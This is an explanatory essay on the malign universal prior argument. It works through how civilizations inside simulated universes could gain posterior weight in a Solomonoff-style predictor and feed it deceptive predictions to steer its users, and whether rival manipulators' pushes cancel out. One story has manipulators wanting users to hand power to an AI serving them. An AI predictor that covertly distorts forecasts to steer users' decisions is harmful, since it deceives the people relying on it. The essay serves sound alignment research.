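# Competition among civilizations trying to manipulate the universal prior

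## How a civilization in another universe could influence a predictor

The universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of data, such as strings of 0s and 1s. It treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight with each extra bit of length. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method for predicting the future from the past, and it is often called the Solomonoff prior. Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. No computer can calculate it exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of prediction with unlimited computing power.

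In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that this ideal has an odd weakness. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent life. The inhabitants could realize that their behavior affects the universal prior, and then act to influence anyone, in any universe, who uses it to make decisions. The literature on this claim is small and informal. LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the discussion, has an index page called *Malign Prior Arguments* that lists about ten posts. If the argument holds for one civilization, though, it should hold for a great many, and they would be unlikely to all want the same thing.

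### The universal prior and its updating

Suppose someone feeds the results of fair coin flips into a universal machine, a fixed programming language in which one can write any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

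The sum excludes any program that only adds unused bits to the end of another program already in it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online tutorial, builds the prior this way and concludes that a preference for simplicity needs no separate assumption, because a short program is more likely to be generated by chance than a long one. Switching to a machine with a different language changes the programs' lengths, and therefore changes their weights by a bounded but potentially enormous factor.

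The probability that the bit after x is a 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an equivalent, more intuitive description for weighted mixtures in general, in which each predictor in a pool has a weight. When a new bit arrives, each predictor's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that bit. A program that outputs definite bits therefore keeps its weight if it was right and drops to zero if it was wrong. The weights are then divided by their total so that they again add up to 1, and a program's resulting weight is its posterior share.

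An invented example with three programs shows the mechanics.

| Program | Length | Output | Share at the start | Share after 01 | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 010101… | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 12 bits | 010111… | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 13 bits | 001100… | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Programs A and B have both matched every bit of 0101, so their weights stay at the 4 to 1 ratio, in A's favor, that their lengths set at the outset. A predicts 0 for the fifth bit and B predicts 1, so the combined prediction is 0 with probability 80 percent. If A were four bits longer, it would still match the data, but B would hold 80 percent of the weight and the prediction would flip to 1.

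A program can also use some of its own bits as coin flips, and each flip that has to come out a certain way adds one bit to its length. Requiring an event with a probability of one in a thousand therefore adds about 10 bits, and one in a million about 20.

If some program of ℓ bits produces the data, the method's total loss over the whole sequence is at most ℓ bits, where the loss on each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the method assigned to it. This bound limits the total loss, but not which predictions it falls on.

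An inductor is a predictor that starts from the universal prior and updates on what it observes. Its users are the people or agents who base decisions on its predictions. In Christiano's example, the users collect bits recorded by a camera, ask the inductor to predict the next ones, and use the predictions to make economically significant decisions. They hope the inductor will converge on the intended model, meaning the programs that describe the users' world and then the camera's location in it.

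*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), an exposition of Christiano's argument, considers different programs that could predict the next thing a person types. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so simulating the whole universe may well take a shorter program than simulating Earth alone, whose starting conditions are messier. The instruction for picking out one person's typing is what makes the program long. Another program runs a quite different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

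That last program is roundabout, but a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which you have to repeat every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text as code.

### Christiano's argument

A manipulator is a civilization that lives inside another program's universe and tries to shape the inductor's predictions for its own ends. The argument for taking manipulators seriously starts from the claim that a very short program can specify a universe. Christiano guessed that Turing machines, the textbook model of a simple computer, need only two to four internal states to run physics rich enough for life.

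Xu estimated how many bytes it takes to specify a universe and where to read its output, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule and can form very intricate patterns. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted the rule into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because manipulators can concentrate on users whose language happens to suit them, but reports a friend's view that the code holds closer to 4 bytes of real information. Xu allows an 8-by-8 block of cells for the starting pattern, which takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. For comparison, one pattern of 10 cells grows forever, and one of 12 cells copies itself in a variant of the game. An instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals adds perhaps 2 bytes. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000.

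The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. Nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 block grows into intelligent life, and a pattern that copies itself is a long way from one that thinks. The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is also wider than it looks, because it equals 80 to 8,000 bits and each extra bit halves a program's weight in the prior. Christiano's estimate was bolder. Setting aside the programs that do nothing interesting, he thought it plausible that such civilizations hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, which corresponds to only 20 or 30 bits. The absolute number of bits matters less than it seems to, because a manipulator's universe only has to be simpler than the other programs that predict equally well.

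To make predictions, a program that simulates a universe must also contain a rule for reading part of that universe as a string of bits. That part is the output channel. Inhabitants who understand their own physics can try to work out which channels have the shortest descriptions. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, the cells alive at the very start are easier to specify than others, and reading a cell directly is simpler than reading it and reversing the value, so a manipulator there would want to control the region around those first cells. Because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, a few small regions could account for most of the available influence. The inhabitants never find out whether a channel works, but they can send on many at once.

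Timing is a difficulty. A program that reads a cell from the first tick will have output a long string before anything lives in its universe, and the data will almost certainly have ruled it out by then. Xu answers that the rule can include a delay, which need not make the program much longer because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Christiano added that the rule could wait for a signal that never occurs naturally. The intended model also needs a starting time, so manipulators are not alone in needing the extra length. Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could tell which channel the program reads, which would make influence harder.

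*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's account of how the inhabitants choose what to broadcast. They search the universes they care about for places where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions, especially places where the version in use gives a lot of weight to the inhabitants' own universe. They pick one place at random, with a probability that reflects its importance and their leverage there, and broadcast the data they expect the predictor there to observe. The broadcast looks like an excellent predictor to users at that place, but it is noise to users elsewhere, whose data soon rule it out.

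The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior, and neither can anyone they can simulate. Real users would have to approximate it. A practical approximation favors programs that run fast, and a program that has to grow a whole civilization before it gives an answer is extremely slow. On this view, manipulators can influence only a prior that nobody they can simulate uses, not the predictors that people do use. One commenter replied that a civilization can influence a process without reproducing it, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess how the government will weigh the panel's advice without simulating the government. Christiano, answering a different critic, said that he had in mind systems that reason abstractly about what the universal prior would predict, without running all the programs. His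 reply supports the argument for users who try to follow the universal prior itself, but much less for predictors that only approximate it.

If the gap closes, the manipulator mostly has to wait. As long as the broadcast matches the users' data, the program keeps its weight, as program B did in the example, while less accurate programs drop out. Eventually the manipulator makes an inaccurate prediction in order to influence a decision. Suppose the users ask whether a certain plan will turn out well, and the manipulator wants them to adopt it. The broadcast then encodes a yes. Later observations may refute the program, but by then the users have acted. Christiano suspected that some civilizations would predict honestly forever, but that most would have an agenda.

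According to Xu, a program that predicts accurately and then deviates needs no extra code for the switch, because the code specifies the physics of a universe and the plan to deviate forms in the minds of its inhabitants. The program is penalized for the improbability of their forming such a plan, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance adds only about 10 bits.

### Why the detour might be shorter

The intended model must also specify where in the universe its data comes from, which makes it longer. Fundamental physics gives a camera's recordings no special status, so the program has to single out Earth among the planets, then one device on Earth, and then describe how the device converts light into bits. Manipulators find the same data by considering only predictors worth influencing, and very few places in any universe contain one.

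Christiano called this narrowing of targets the "anthropic update," after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer is in one situation and not another. In Xu's rough estimate, perhaps one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a universal machine that gives a particular manipulator a large weight, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. A manipulator who ignores the rest can give each remaining target between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

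Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, restates the comparison with two universes, Predictoria, where the users live, and Adversaria, where the manipulators live. Wyeth at first rejected the argument because a description that goes through Adversaria must also specify the right planet in Predictoria, so going through Adversaria seemed to save nothing. Wyeth reconsidered after noticing that the universal prior does not presume that data reach a living or thinking thing. The data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision makers, and that interest supplies most of the information needed to locate the data. Wyeth leaves open whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics.

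An example with invented numbers shows how sharply the outcome depends on these description lengths. Suppose the users' universe takes 300 bits to describe and the camera's address takes 200, so the intended model takes 500 bits. The manipulators' universe also takes 300 bits, their output channel takes 30, and their unlikely decision to take part takes 10. If they spread their effort evenly over 2^100 data streams, matching this particular one adds another 100 bits, for a total of 440. Once both programs have matched all the data, the manipulators' posterior share is 2^60 times that of the intended model, or about a billion billion. If the camera's address took only 100 bits, the intended model would instead be favored by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. Since both totals include 300 bits for the universe, the outcome depends on whether the address is longer than the 140 bits that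 the manipulators need for the channel, the decision and the choice of stream. Nobody has a good estimate of either quantity.

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is harmless in practice. Adversaria would need simple physics, intelligent life that evolves early enough for its date to have a short description, a great deal of computing power, and inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes. It may also have to coordinate with any rivals attempting the same thing.

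### More than one manipulator

The argument allows for manipulators in many universes. The number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so many programs slightly longer than the shortest one that gives rise to a manipulator may also do so. An 8-by-8 block alone allows 2^64 starting patterns, and even if nearly all of them produce no manipulator, the number that do could be large. The resulting civilizations would have evolved separately and had no contact with one another, so there is little reason to expect them to share values.

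In a story from David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, humanity asks a truthful oracle whether to fight its alien neighbors or give in to their territorial demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation run to influence oracles like it, so it estimates what sorts of civilization would run one. It finds that human values are unusual among these civilizations and the aliens' values are more common, so it predicts that the humans will be happier if they concede. The advice depends on the whole distribution of manipulators rather than on any single one. Matolcsi adds that the manipulators all want the users to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of the manipulators' values and serves it.

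Wei Dai, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, also expects simulators to push the predictor in many directions, and thinks its users would have good reason to study the pattern of those pushes instead of assuming that they cancel out. Xu had already considered the objection that the pushes would cancel out.

The effect on a predictor depends largely on how competing civilizations would divide the weight that one alone might have held, and on whether their opposing distortions would offset each other in the combined prediction. Rivals might have to use more and more resources to outweigh one another, or they might find a way to act on a shared set of goals without ever communicating. Programs that simulate another universe can hold a large share of the posterior, which may be called foreign influence, and still make honest predictions. Malign influence is the part that distorts predictions in ways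 that harm the predictor's users, and competition could plausibly increase or reduce it.

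## How the weight is divided when there are many manipulators

The inductor never picks one winner among the programs that match its data. Each one keeps a posterior share, which is its own weight divided by the weight of every program that still agrees with the observations:

share of p = 2^(−ℓ(p)) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that fit the data.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the universal prior as combining two old pieces of advice. Epicurus, around 300 BC, recommended keeping every theory consistent with the evidence, and William of Ockham recommended keeping only the simplest. The prior keeps every consistent theory but gives the simpler ones more weight.

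In an invented example, the intended model takes 100 bits and three rival manipulators, A, B and C, have programs of 90, 91 and 92 bits. All four have matched the data so far. If the intended model has a weight of 1, A has 1,024, B has 512 and C has 256, for a total of 1,793. Adding a fourth rival, D, at 90 bits raises the total to 2,817.

| Program | Length | Share without D | Share with D |
|---|---|---|---|
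| Intended model | 100 bits | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| A | 90 bits | 57% | 36% |
| B | 91 bits | 29% | 18% |
| C | 92 bits | 14% | 9% |
| D | 90 bits | – | 36% |
| All manipulators | | 99.94% | 99.96% |

Adding D cuts every other program's share to 64 percent of what it was. This dilution is the same for manipulators and the intended model because the formula depends only on length. A still has twice the share of B and 1,024 times the share of the intended model. The manipulators' combined share rises slightly, even though A, B and C each lose share. These shares don't depend on what the rivals predict next, so they don't show whether opposing predictions offset each other.

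A did most of the damage to users, since the intended model's share of the weight would fall to 0.1 percent even if A were the only rival. The number of rivals matters much more when no single rival outweighs the intended model. If every manipulator needed 105 bits, each would have 1/32 of the intended model's weight and could do little alone, but 32 of them together would match it, and a thousand would reduce its share to 3 percent.

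The number of rivals matters most to a manipulator that would otherwise be winning. In an exchange prompted by Michael Cohen's critique of the malign prior argument, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano gave the example of a civilization with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. It holds 99.9 percent of the posterior and would still hold 99.8 percent if its weight fell by half, so it can be careless without losing much. Christiano noted that this could fail if other civilizations were trying to control the same sequence. With an equally strong rival, the first civilization would hold only 50 percent, and halving its weight would cut its share to 33 percent. Extra weight that would barely help a lone manipulator is therefore worth having when there are rivals, and perhaps worth giving something up to get.

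### Counting civilizations instead of programs

So far each rival has had one program, but a civilization has many. Two programs can run the same universe and read their output from different places in it, and the same people live in both. When Cohen discussed what the inhabitants might want "their Turing machine" to output, Christiano replied that they live in infinitely many programs and care about the combined weight of the ones they can get to output the desired sequence.

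The relevant weight is therefore a sum over programs. A civilization that succeeds through one program of 91 bits and two of 92 bits has exactly the same weight as a civilization with a single program of 90 bits. The intended model's weight is also a sum, since many programs describe the users' world and find the camera. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights a hypothesis by the probability of sampling it at random, instead of by the length of its shortest program. The lengths in the table can likewise be read as the length of the one program that would have the same weight as everything a civilization controls.

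This favors civilizations that can use many channels at once. It also means that small variations on one program do not count as new rivals, because a version of A's program with an idle instruction added still contains A's inhabitants, with the same goals.

### One leader or a long tail

If one manipulator had nearly all the weight, competition would hardly matter. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that one simple universe might have most of the influence over any given version of the prior, because each extra bit of description length halves a civilization's weight.

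Each extra bit halves the weight of a single civilization, but there may be more civilizations at longer lengths. Even if a leader at 89 bits has only one rival at 90 bits, one at 91, one at 92 and so on without end, it has only half of the manipulators' total weight. To hold 90 percent against a thousand rivals of equal length, a leader would need to be about 13 bits shorter than them.

If N(k) manipulators have programs of length k, their combined weight is N(k) × 2^(−k). Suppose N(k) grows in proportion to 2^(ak), with a between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of length then multiplies the number of manipulators by 2^a and halves the weight of each, so their combined weight is multiplied by 2^(a−1). The weights at successive lengths form a geometric series, and the shortest length accounts for a fraction 1 − 2^(a−1) of the total.

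| Growth rate a | Share of the shortest length | Lengths needed for half the weight | Lengths needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 10 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 100 | 333 |

All manipulators at the shortest length divide the 29 percent or 7 percent share, and if there is only one, it gets the whole share. With a = 0.9 and a single leader, half the total weight is spread over about 590 civilizations.

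The Kraft inequality, a basic result in coding theory, limits how long the tail can be. If no program in a set is the beginning of another, the programs' weights add up to at most 1, because the random coin flips that define the prior can start with at most one of them. N(k) therefore cannot keep doubling with every bit forever, since every length would then contribute the same weight and the sum would be infinite.

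The Kraft inequality rules out an endless flat tail, but it does not determine how soon the tail must thin out. For example, if N(k) were 2^k/(2k²) and the shortest manipulator were 100 bits long, the total weight would stay well below 1, as required, but the shortest length would hold only 1 percent of the manipulators' weight. Lengths from 100 to 199 bits would hold about half, and longer ones the rest, so no single length would dominate.

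Xu's example, the Game of Life, gives a reason to expect a long tail. All 2^64 of the 8-by-8 starting blocks take the same number of bits to write out in full. If one block in a million gave rise to a civilization, there would be about 18 trillion such blocks, and none would have the advantage of a shorter description. Adding a cell to the block takes one more bit and doubles the number of patterns. As long as the successful fraction stays the same, the number of civilizations doubles too, which is the case of a = 1. The Kraft limit applies here because the program also has to state the size of the block, and most large sizes take more bits to state.

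All 18 trillion blocks would run under the same rule. One set of physical laws could therefore dominate the prior, as Xu suggests, while trillions of civilizations with separate histories shared the weight. Whether those civilizations would be rivals depends on how strongly evolution under the same laws tends to produce the same goals, which nobody knows.

A universe's weight depends on the total length of its description, which includes its physics, the output channel, the inhabitants' decision to take part and their choice of a data stream to imitate. A universe with more complex physics can therefore have more weight than a simpler one. Suppose universe X takes 100 bits to specify, but only one in a thousand of its possible histories leads to an attempt at manipulation, which adds about 10 bits. Its inhabitants spread their effort evenly over 2^60 streams, which adds 60 more, for a total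 of about 170. Universe Y takes 120 bits, but its inhabitants nearly always try, and they choose among only 2^30 streams, for a total of about 150. Y therefore has about a million times X's weight at any stream that both target.

Xu makes a similar argument based on how much data the inductor will have seen before it makes an important decision. Xu puts the complexity of that data at a megabyte or more, against the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed for a universe with life. That would leave plenty of room for programs to spend extra bits on a universe whose inhabitants are especially likely to care about this decision. The intended model has to account for the same megabyte, so this room alone gives manipulators no advantage over it. But the extra room makes it less likely that the leader is simply the shortest universe that contains life.

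Xu's second reason to expect few competitors is that civilizations with different values care about different decisions. That would reduce competition over minor decisions. The argument seems weaker for the most important ones, such as Xu's example of a decision worth manipulating, the choice of which program to write and run next, because civilizations with nearly any goals would want to influence them.

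### Manipulators and the decisions they could target

How crowded a decision is depends on how many manipulators there are and how many decisions they choose between. A commenter under Xu's post compared this to counting pigeons and holes, and complained that verbal arguments make it hard to tell which are more numerous. The commenter wanted to know how many universes full of would-be manipulators there are among programs up to one length, and how many people making decisions with the prior there are among programs up to another. The commenter wrote that the answer is central, but that none of the counterarguments Xu discusses deals with this question. The two groups might even live in the same programs, because anyone who could use the prior would need a universe that allows enormous computations.

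Suppose there are 1,000 manipulators and about a million (2^20) decisions, and each manipulator can divide its weight among any number of decisions. A manipulator that puts all its weight on one decision has 2^20 times the weight of the intended model there.

If each of the thousand manipulators picks one decision at random, about one decision in a thousand has a manipulator. The manipulator has practically all of the posterior at those decisions, and users everywhere else are safe. If each manipulator instead spreads its weight over all the decisions, it has the same weight as the intended model at each one. Together, the manipulators then have 99.9 percent of the posterior at every decision, divided equally among them.

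The average weight per decision is the same whether manipulators concentrate their weight on one decision or spread it over many, but the outcomes for users are very different. The manipulators also have good reason to prefer spreading it. A thousandth of the influence over each of a million decisions adds up to full control of about a thousand, while concentration yields control of one. Once a manipulator has almost all of the posterior at one decision, further weight there is wasted.

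Concentrating on a random subset of targets changes who the users' rivals are without increasing the total weight aimed at the users. Cohen, working through part of this with Christiano, reasoned that if a manipulator narrows its targets enough to save 7 bits on each, there is a 99 percent chance that it has not picked our world, so we are probably fine. But manipulators in different universes will choose differently, and about 1 percent of them will choose us, which cancels the 7 bits that each of them saved. The total increases only when many manipulators narrow their choice to the same targets, as they might with the most important decisions.

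Cohen also estimated the sizes in bits, allowing 18 for a civilization to arise and another 18 for the program not to have started its output too early. He first allowed 40 for guessing a channel that the inhabitants can control, then lowered this to 25 during the discussion. He added 15 for deciding to broadcast the data of important predictors and 5 for deciding to deviate later on. With the lower figure for the channel, the total is 81 bits.

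He compared this with a program that contains no manipulators and directly encodes the instruction to consider only data that important decisions depend on, for which he allowed 30 bits. This program benefits as much as the manipulators do from ignoring unimportant data, and it belongs in the denominator of the formula with everything else that fits the data. On these figures it would outweigh the manipulators by 51 bits, or about two quadrillion to one.

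The figures are very uncertain. Cohen's range was 15 to 60 bits for the channel and 18 to 100 for the direct program, and if every figure were at the end of its range that favors manipulators, they would win comfortably. The last two steps together imply that only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior, which Christiano found surprising but not indefensible. He also thought that for any short program that searches for important predictors, a simpler one would search for some pattern a civilization could deliberately create. Cohen's first impression was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

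Counting more rivals would not raise the manipulators' total weight in Cohen's estimate, because at least its last two steps are fractions of a whole population of civilizations and so already include all the rivals. The 5 bits, for example, mean that 31 of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so only because they hope to survive. Xu's 16 bytes, by contrast, is the length of one program, and the weight of other manipulators has to be added to that program's weight, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

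Wei Dai counts differently in the comment that Wyeth quotes. Suppose the users' universe and the manipulators' universe have the same physics but different starting conditions, and the manipulators build a trillion physical copies of the users' world. Describing the users' world as one of those copies takes about as many bits as describing it as the original, because in both cases the program runs the physics and then points to a place. Together, the copies would then have about a trillion times the weight of the original.

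Dai adds that the argument requires civilizations like the manipulators to have, in total, not much less weight than civilizations like the users. This assumes that a civilization at the users' stage is fairly likely to go on to run such simulations. Some would be unwilling or unable to, but Dai expects that the others could each make more than enough copies to compensate.

The figure of a trillion copies is an assumption, and the whole advantage comes from it. The advantage also depends on every copy being of the same users. If the manipulators copied a trillion different groups of users instead, they could make only one copy of each, and each group would be about as likely to be the original as the copy. The pigeonhole argument therefore applies again, with copies in place of manipulators.

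### How the universal machine changes the leader

The ranking of the manipulators depends on the universal machine, because program lengths do. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates from one language to the other, so switching machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreters between two machines take 50 bits in each direction, a manipulator that leads by more than 100 bits on one machine must also lead on the other, but one with a smaller lead might fall behind its rival.

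Leads that large are hard to find. Xu's figures for the length of the Game of Life's rule range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a difference of 720 bits. Changing the language might also lengthen the descriptions of other universes, but there is no reason to expect it to lengthen them all equally. In a hypothetical case with three manipulators, a change of a few bits is enough to reverse their order.

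| Manipulator | Length on machine U | Share on U | Length on machine V | Share on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 bits | 97% | 104 bits | 0.04% |
| B | 95 bits | 3% | 93 bits | 89% |
| C | 100 bits | 0.1% | 96 bits | 11% |

Each share is a fraction of the manipulators' combined weight. A would have almost all of that weight for users who chose machine U, and almost none for users who chose V.

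Manipulators can predict this and have an incentive to specialize. In a story Christiano wrote for the exchange with Cohen, a civilization finds that its physics amounts to a Turing machine with 22 states. It studies a vast number of simulated civilizations and learns that perhaps one in a million defines the universal prior with something equivalent to Turing machines. It then aims its efforts at those civilizations.

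If many civilizations reason like this, each universal machine will have its own specialists. Fewer rivals will then compete over each decision, but they will be the ones with the greatest weight there. If a billion manipulators were spread evenly over a million kinds of machine, a thousand would still target each kind. The spread would probably be uneven, because some machines are much more natural to invent than others. Machines that many civilizations invent independently offer more decisions to influence, so they would presumably attract more manipulators.

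This supports a limited version of Xu's claim. A single universe could easily dominate on one machine and be negligible on another, so nobody can identify the dominant universe without first fixing the machine. It also means that choosing an unusual machine only changes which manipulators have the most weight, unless, as Xu proposes, the users pick the machine in a way that outsiders cannot predict.

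### Taking over other universes

Xu describes one way a leader could extend its lead. A manipulator that influences important decisions might gain control of the universe where the users live. It could then also use that universe to influence the prior, win more decisions, and take over more universes. Xu suggests that, in the limit, the manipulators that are simplest according to a given version of the prior might have most of the influence over it. But Xu points out that each additional universe takes longer to describe and adds exponentially less weight, and concludes that the effect "might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing."

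A leader that took over every other manipulator's universe would have all of the manipulators' weight, so its weight could grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by its original share. For a single leader, using growth rates from the earlier table, this limit is a factor of 3.4 (just under 2 bits) at a growth rate of 0.5 and a factor of 15 (about 4 bits) at 0.9.

A few bits would hardly matter against the intended model, where the margins in these examples reach 10 bits or more. They can be decisive among rivals, because a factor of 15 raises the leader's share of the manipulators' weight from 7 percent to all of it. But a leader with 7 percent would have to take over almost 600 universes just to reach half, while every rival tried to do the same. A leader that already had 90 percent could take over the rest much more easily, but would gain little. So the recursive argument adds most where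 Xu's claim of a single dominant universe is false.

The calculation covers only universes that already contain manipulators, and those may be the hardest to take over. Xu notes that people who understand that the prior can be manipulated may refuse to base decisions on it, and anyone able to manipulate it would understand this. The easier targets are universes whose inhabitants trust the prior and have never thought of manipulating it. Taking over one of those would add weight that no manipulator had before, diluting the shares of rival manipulators and of the intended model. For the influence to work, its inhabitants would have to make important decisions using something close enough to the universal prior, and nostalgebraist doubts that this is possible in any universe a program can run. The manipulators would also need an output channel that started after they took control.

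Even where all of this works, a universe goes to the manipulator that leads on the machine its inhabitants use, which may not be the machine on which the universe has a short description. Suppose a universe is very simple to describe on machine U, but its inhabitants make their decisions with machine V. In the example above, B would take over that universe and then gain weight on U, where A had been far ahead.

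## Whether opposing manipulations cancel out

Once manipulators hold most of an inductor's weight, its prediction depends on which way each of them pushes. Xu considers the objection that these pushes would cancel out. The manipulators are unlikely to share preferences, so on any given decision about as many should push one way as the other. They can work this out, so they would expect to have almost no influence and would not try. If a few tried anyway, their efforts would cancel too.

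Xu's first reply is that few universes will probably have both enough weight and an interest in the same decision, so a manipulator would have nobody to cancel its influence. This is least likely to hold for the most important decisions, so the objection still needs an answer when many manipulators try to influence the same decision.

### Balance does not restore accuracy

In an invented example, the users ask whether a plan will succeed. The intended model gives success a probability of 90 percent, but manipulators hold 99.9 percent of the posterior. Half of their weight belongs to manipulators who want the users to adopt the plan and so predict success with certainty. The other half belongs to manipulators who want the users to reject it and predict failure with certainty. The combined probability of success is

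0.001 × 0.9 + 0.4995 × 1 + 0.4995 × 0 = 0.5004.

The opposing manipulations offset each other at 50 percent, whatever the correct probability is, so the users get that answer instead of 90 percent.

More generally, if the intended model gives success probability q, manipulators hold a share m of the weight, and a fraction b of that weight predicts success, the prediction is (1 − m)q + mb. When m is close to 1, the prediction is close to q only if b is also close to q. In the example, about 90 percent of the manipulators' weight would have to predict success for the manipulations to cancel out, but the number of manipulators who want the plan adopted is unrelated to how likely it is to work.

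Manipulators who push a forecast as hard as they can in opposite directions won't balance around the correct value. If the correct forecast is 90 percent, they can raise it by only 10 points but can lower it by 90. Their effects could cancel if they made only small changes. For example, if half of them added 5 points and half subtracted 5, the average would still be 90. The idea that opposing errors cancel probably comes from cases like a set of cheap thermometers, whose errors scatter around the true temperature.

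The users could in principle recover the 90 percent if they knew that the manipulators contributed exactly 0.4995 to the total. They would subtract 0.4995 from 0.5004 and divide the remainder by 0.001. If they thought the contribution was 0.4996, they would get 80 percent instead, so an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in their estimate changes the answer by 10 points.

### How fine the balance has to be

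Users choosing between two actions only need to know which is better, and opposing manipulations are less likely to change that ranking than to change the probabilities. Suppose the intended model gives one action a 90 percent chance of going well and the other 10 percent. Half of the manipulators' weight predicts that the first will go well and the second badly, and the other half predicts the reverse. The combined probabilities of going well are 0.5004 and 0.4996. The better action still leads, but by 0.0008 instead of 0.8.

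This lead is so small that the users choose the worse action if the camp favoring it outweighs the other by more than about one part in 1,250 of the manipulators' total weight. A split of 50.05 to 49.95 would be enough. The table gives the same calculation for manipulators with less of the posterior. Its last column shows this threshold as a fraction of the manipulators' weight.

| Manipulators' share of the posterior | Better action, exact balance | Worse action, exact balance | Imbalance that reverses the choice |
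|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 54% | 46% | 9% |
| 99% | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 50.04% | 49.96% | 0.08% |

Cancellation works well when the manipulators hold about as much weight as the intended model, because reversing the choice would take a 90 to 10 split among them. If the manipulators dominate the posterior, cancellation has to be almost perfect to prevent a reversal.

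Chance alone would rarely produce such a balance. If N equally weighted manipulators each pick a side by tossing a coin, the typical imbalance is 1/√N, so reducing it to one part in 1,250 takes about 1.6 million manipulators. With 100 or 10,000 manipulators, the users would choose the worse action 46 percent of the time. That falls to 21 percent with a million manipulators and about 0.6 percent with ten million.

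Those figures assume equal weights, the most favorable case for cancellation. When some manipulators have much shorter programs than others, a few of them decide the outcome. The next table uses the earlier model, in which the number of manipulators grows in proportion to 2^(ak) with program length k, starting from a single leader. It again assumes that each manipulator picks a side at random.

| Growth rate a | Typical imbalance | Multiple of the 0.08% that reverses the choice |
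|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 720 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 450 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 115 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 12 |

At a growth rate of 0.9, half the weight is spread over about 590 civilizations, but the imbalance is still more than a hundred times too large, so the users would choose almost at random. Even at 0.999, they would pick the worse action about one time in five.

Xu therefore claims more than necessary in the first reply. Manipulation can succeed in a decision that no single universe dominates, as long as the weights are uneven. The objection is correct that random pushes average out to zero over many decisions, but this does not help the users. They make each decision once, and a later error in the opposite direction does not undo an earlier one.

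### Whether manipulators would give up

The prediction that nobody will try is unstable if each manipulator considers only its own effort. If all the others gave up, one that kept trying would face no opposition and get everything it wanted.

One manipulator among many is also more likely to make a difference than the objection implies. The chance is like that of casting the deciding vote in an election. If 100 other manipulators of equal weight pick sides at random, they tie about 8 percent of the time, and then one more decides the outcome. With a million others, they tie 0.08 percent of the time. That chance would justify a modest effort, though not a great one, given that the prize might be a universe. Xu also suggests that rivals could take turns at random, or trade acausally and push together.

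A commenter on Xu's post expected the effort to be pointless for a different reason: the manipulators would not know which way to push. They don't know what question the predictor's users are asking, and because their universe is simple, many users may be running it, each needing a different push. The commenter thought this sounded more "blindly mischievous" than malign. Xu answered that manipulators can choose at random among the important decisions that others make with the prior.

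That reply seems right but incomplete. A manipulator that chooses its target first, as in Christiano's account, also knows what the users there are asking. The users, however, see only the combined prediction, so they cannot tell which way anyone is pushing them.

### What the manipulators have in common

The discussion so far has assumed that the two sides are equally common, so that only chance favors one over the other. But a goal may not have an equally common opposite. Manipulations cancel where the manipulators disagree, so the influence of any goal that most of them share would remain.

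Another commenter under Xu's post applied the cancellation argument to the inhabitants of a single universe. The commenter argued that intelligent beings identify with whatever distinguishes them from their neighbors, so they care mainly about opposing one another. A very short program cannot contain those distinguishing traits, and even if it could, they would cancel out. Such a universe could at most bring about elsewhere the kind of life that tends to evolve within it. The commenter compared this to humans spending a billion years to get slime molds re-created, and expected the inhabitants to fight a war over the output instead.

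Xu replied that acausal trade and the exponential fall in weight make a war unlikely. The fall in weight only separates civilizations in different universes, but civilizations in the same universe don't need acausal trade because they can negotiate directly. The commenter's remainder may still matter, since a shared preference that nobody would fight a war for could tip a balance that one part in 1,250 can upset.

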